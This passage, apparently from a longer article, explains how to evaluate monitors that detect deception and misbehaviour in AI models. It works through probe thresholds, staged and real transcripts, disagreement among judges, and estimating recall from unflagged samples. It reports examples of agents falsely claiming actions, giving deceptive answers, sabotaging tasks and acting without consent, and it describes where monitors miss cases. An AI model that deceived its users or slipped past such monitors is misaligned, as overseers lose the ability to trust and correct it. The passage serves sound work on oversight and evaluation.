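The true rate is close to the flagged share here only because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. If recall stayed at 84% but the false positive rate were 1% for both models, the true rates would be 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking. The monitor's precision would be 80% on o3 but only 53% on gpt-5-thinking. The true rate would also have fallen more between the two models than the flagged share did.

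A summary by AEI, an American think tank, presents the flagged shares as the rates of deceptive reasoning and the 84% as the share of all deceptive cases caught. It does not mention that the 84% comes from an internal dataset.

### A probe at a 1% false positive rate

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents that carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. The researchers put the agents under pressure, for instance by corrupting a file or limiting the number of searches. One agent reported deleting a set of emails when it had deleted none.

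Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the labels by comparing the agents' reports with records of what they had done. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and calculated the probes' scores from its internal activity. Such probes can find patterns in a transcript but do not measure the internal state of the agent that wrote it.

The test of the probe for explicit false claims used 37 positive runs and 295 negative ones, a base rate of 11%. Its AUC-ROC was 0.979. Recall varied enormously with the threshold:

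| False positive rate per turn | Runs with false claims caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 19% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 57% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

Recall is measured per run, but the false positive rate is measured per turn, and a run in the benchmark averages 16 turns. At a 1% false positive rate, about 15% of honest runs would contain at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

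The AUC-ROC suggests that the false alarms were more concentrated than that. A ROC curve that passes through a recall of 19% and a false positive rate of f has an area of at most 1 − 0.81f. If Zhang and colleagues calculated the area over runs, their value of 0.979 means that f was at most 2.6%, or seven of the 295 negative runs. At the 5% setting, recall is 100%, so this argument gives no limit. If the turns were independent, 56% of honest runs would contain a false alarm.

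A second test used probes for concealment and evasive wording as well as false claims. The probes caught 18% of the 39 positive runs at the 1% setting and 74% at the 5% setting. Nearly all the positives were still explicit false claims, so the test shows little about how well the probes detect omissions.

### Staged sabotage and real transcripts

Deceptive or harmful behaviour is rare in normal use, so testers often set up situations that provoke it, which can greatly raise the base rate. In the GPT-5 card, 87% of o3's responses were classified as deceptive when testers removed the images from questions about them, compared with the 4.8% that the monitor flagged in representative conversations.

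Staged examples of misbehaviour, like injected faults in cars, may also be easier to detect than natural ones. A model told to sabotage a task may leave obvious traces, while natural misbehaviour may be only an overconfident claim or an unrequested change to a file.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) allows a partial comparison. It describes a monitor that rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The table shows the monitor's recall on two staged datasets and on OpenAI-labelled transcripts from the company's own use of the agents. For the real transcripts, a rating of at least 3 counts as an alarm.

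| Test cases | Recall |
|---|---|
| Staged: OAI-repo-sabotage | 100% |
| Staged: BashArena | 99.1% |
| 21 real transcripts labelled severity 3 | 97.6% |
| 63 real transcripts labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% |
| Real severity 3 cases, with their category removed from the monitor's instructions | under 50% |

Clear real cases were almost as easy to detect as staged ones. Detection dropped more for borderline cases. If all 84 real transcripts counted as severity 3, recall would be 76%, so labelling affects the result much more than whether cases are staged or clear real ones.

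The monitor classified each of the 21 transcripts ten times, but the 210 results are not independent. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, its true recall for such cases could be as low as 84%. OpenAI also does not say how it found the transcripts. If an earlier version of the monitor had flagged them, the test would over-represent misbehaviour that this kind of monitor can already detect.

The last row simulates a new type of misbehaviour, much like holding back a whole type of fault when testing a driving monitor. With the category removed, the monitor still rated 95% of the cases at least 2, but it gave fewer than half a 3 or 4, the ratings that people mainly review. OpenAI is developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

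These results include no precision or false positive rate. A fuller test would add honest transcripts from the same users and tasks, and report natural and staged cases separately. METR's MALT dataset allows this split for software and research agents. *RH-Detect* (2026) describes MALT as containing natural and prompted misbehaviour, along with harmless runs that reviewers have checked.

### When judges disagree about deception

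For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software engineering, two researchers independently labelled 100 responses. They agreed on 92% of the cases where a model might actively mislead the user and on 90% of the more passive cases. A third researcher settled their disagreements. The best of three model judges matched the final labels 94% of the time.

Agreement of 92% can be excellent or poor, depending on how common deception is. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

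κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call half of the responses deceptive, they would agree on 50% by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84. If each calls only 5% deceptive, chance agreement rises to 90.5% and the kappa falls to 0.16. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a model judge and human labels, but in a staged game where agents bid against each other for work.

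Errors in the labels also limit the score a monitor can get. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are deceptive and that a judge labels 94% of each kind correctly. The judge would label 47 of the deceptive responses and 57 of the honest ones as deceptive, 104 in total. A perfect monitor that flagged exactly the 50 deceptive responses would then appear to have a precision of 94% but a recall of 45% (47/104).

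The human labels can be wrong too. OpenAI tested a model that checks GPT-5's answers for factual errors, and the model agreed with people on 75% of claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find real errors that the people had missed.

Sometimes the monitor and the judge have different information or apply different rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a monitor can detect when an agent acted without the user's consent. Manual review showed that most of the apparent misses came from these differences. In some cases, the user gave approval in a later message that the monitor could not see. In others, the monitor and the judge disagreed about which file operation needed approval.

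Judges may also leave difficult cases undecided. In *AgentDecept*, GPT-6 Astra had a deception rate of 1.7%, based on seven of the 405 runs with a clear verdict. Another 72 runs had no clear verdict. Including them, the rate could be anywhere from 1.5%, if all 72 were honest, to 16.6%, if all were deceptive.

*ASSERT* (2026) audits GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 simulated conversations. It treats the choice of judge, simulated user and standard of evidence as part of the measurement. It reports that 82% of conversations complied with its rules under one set of choices, then repeats the analysis with other choices. Evaluators of monitors could similarly report recall under both a strict and a lenient definition of deception.

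### Recall when people review only the alarms

Reviewing flagged cases shows a monitor's precision but not how many cases it missed. This also limits comparisons between models. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor rated 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's at severity 3 or higher. These are counts of alarms, so the true numbers could be lower if many alarms were false or higher if the monitor missed many cases. Outside staged tests, every severity 4 alarm that OpenAI had seen by then was false.

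Reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate recall in real use. Suppose a monitor flags 2,100 of 100,000 responses, and reviewers confirm that 1,701 of them are deceptive, a precision of 81%. If recall were 84%, as on OpenAI's internal dataset, the monitor would have missed 324 deceptive responses, about one in 300 of the 97,900 it did not flag.

Now suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the unflagged responses at random and find ten that are deceptive. This changes the estimate considerably:

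- Estimated misses = 97,900 × 10 / 1,000 = 979
- Estimated recall = 1,701 / (1,701 + 979) = 63%

The monitor and its precision have not changed, but the recall estimate has fallen by 21 percentage points. Because the sample is small, with ten cases in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the share of deceptive responses runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so recall could be between 49% and 78%. If the reviewers had found no deceptive responses in the sample, the monitor could still have missed about 360, which would put recall at 82%.

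Reviewers' mistakes matter more in the unflagged sample than among the flagged cases. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of honest responses as deceptive, they would find about ten "misses" in 1,000 unflagged responses even if the monitor had missed nothing. At least two people should therefore check every apparent miss, preferably without knowing whether the monitor flagged it. They should also recheck some responses the first reviewer called honest, because correcting only one kind of mistake would bias the estimate.

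Stratified sampling can save work here too, if reviewers check more of the responses with medium scores. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, 13.6% of tasks, or about 7,400, had a severity rating of 1 or 2. That is more than 200 for every task rated 3 or higher, so reviewing a sample is more practical than reviewing them all. But reviewers also need a large sample of responses rated 0. If one in 500 of 90,000 such responses were deceptive, the monitor would have missed 180 cases, and reviewers who checked only the responses just below the alarm threshold would find none of them.
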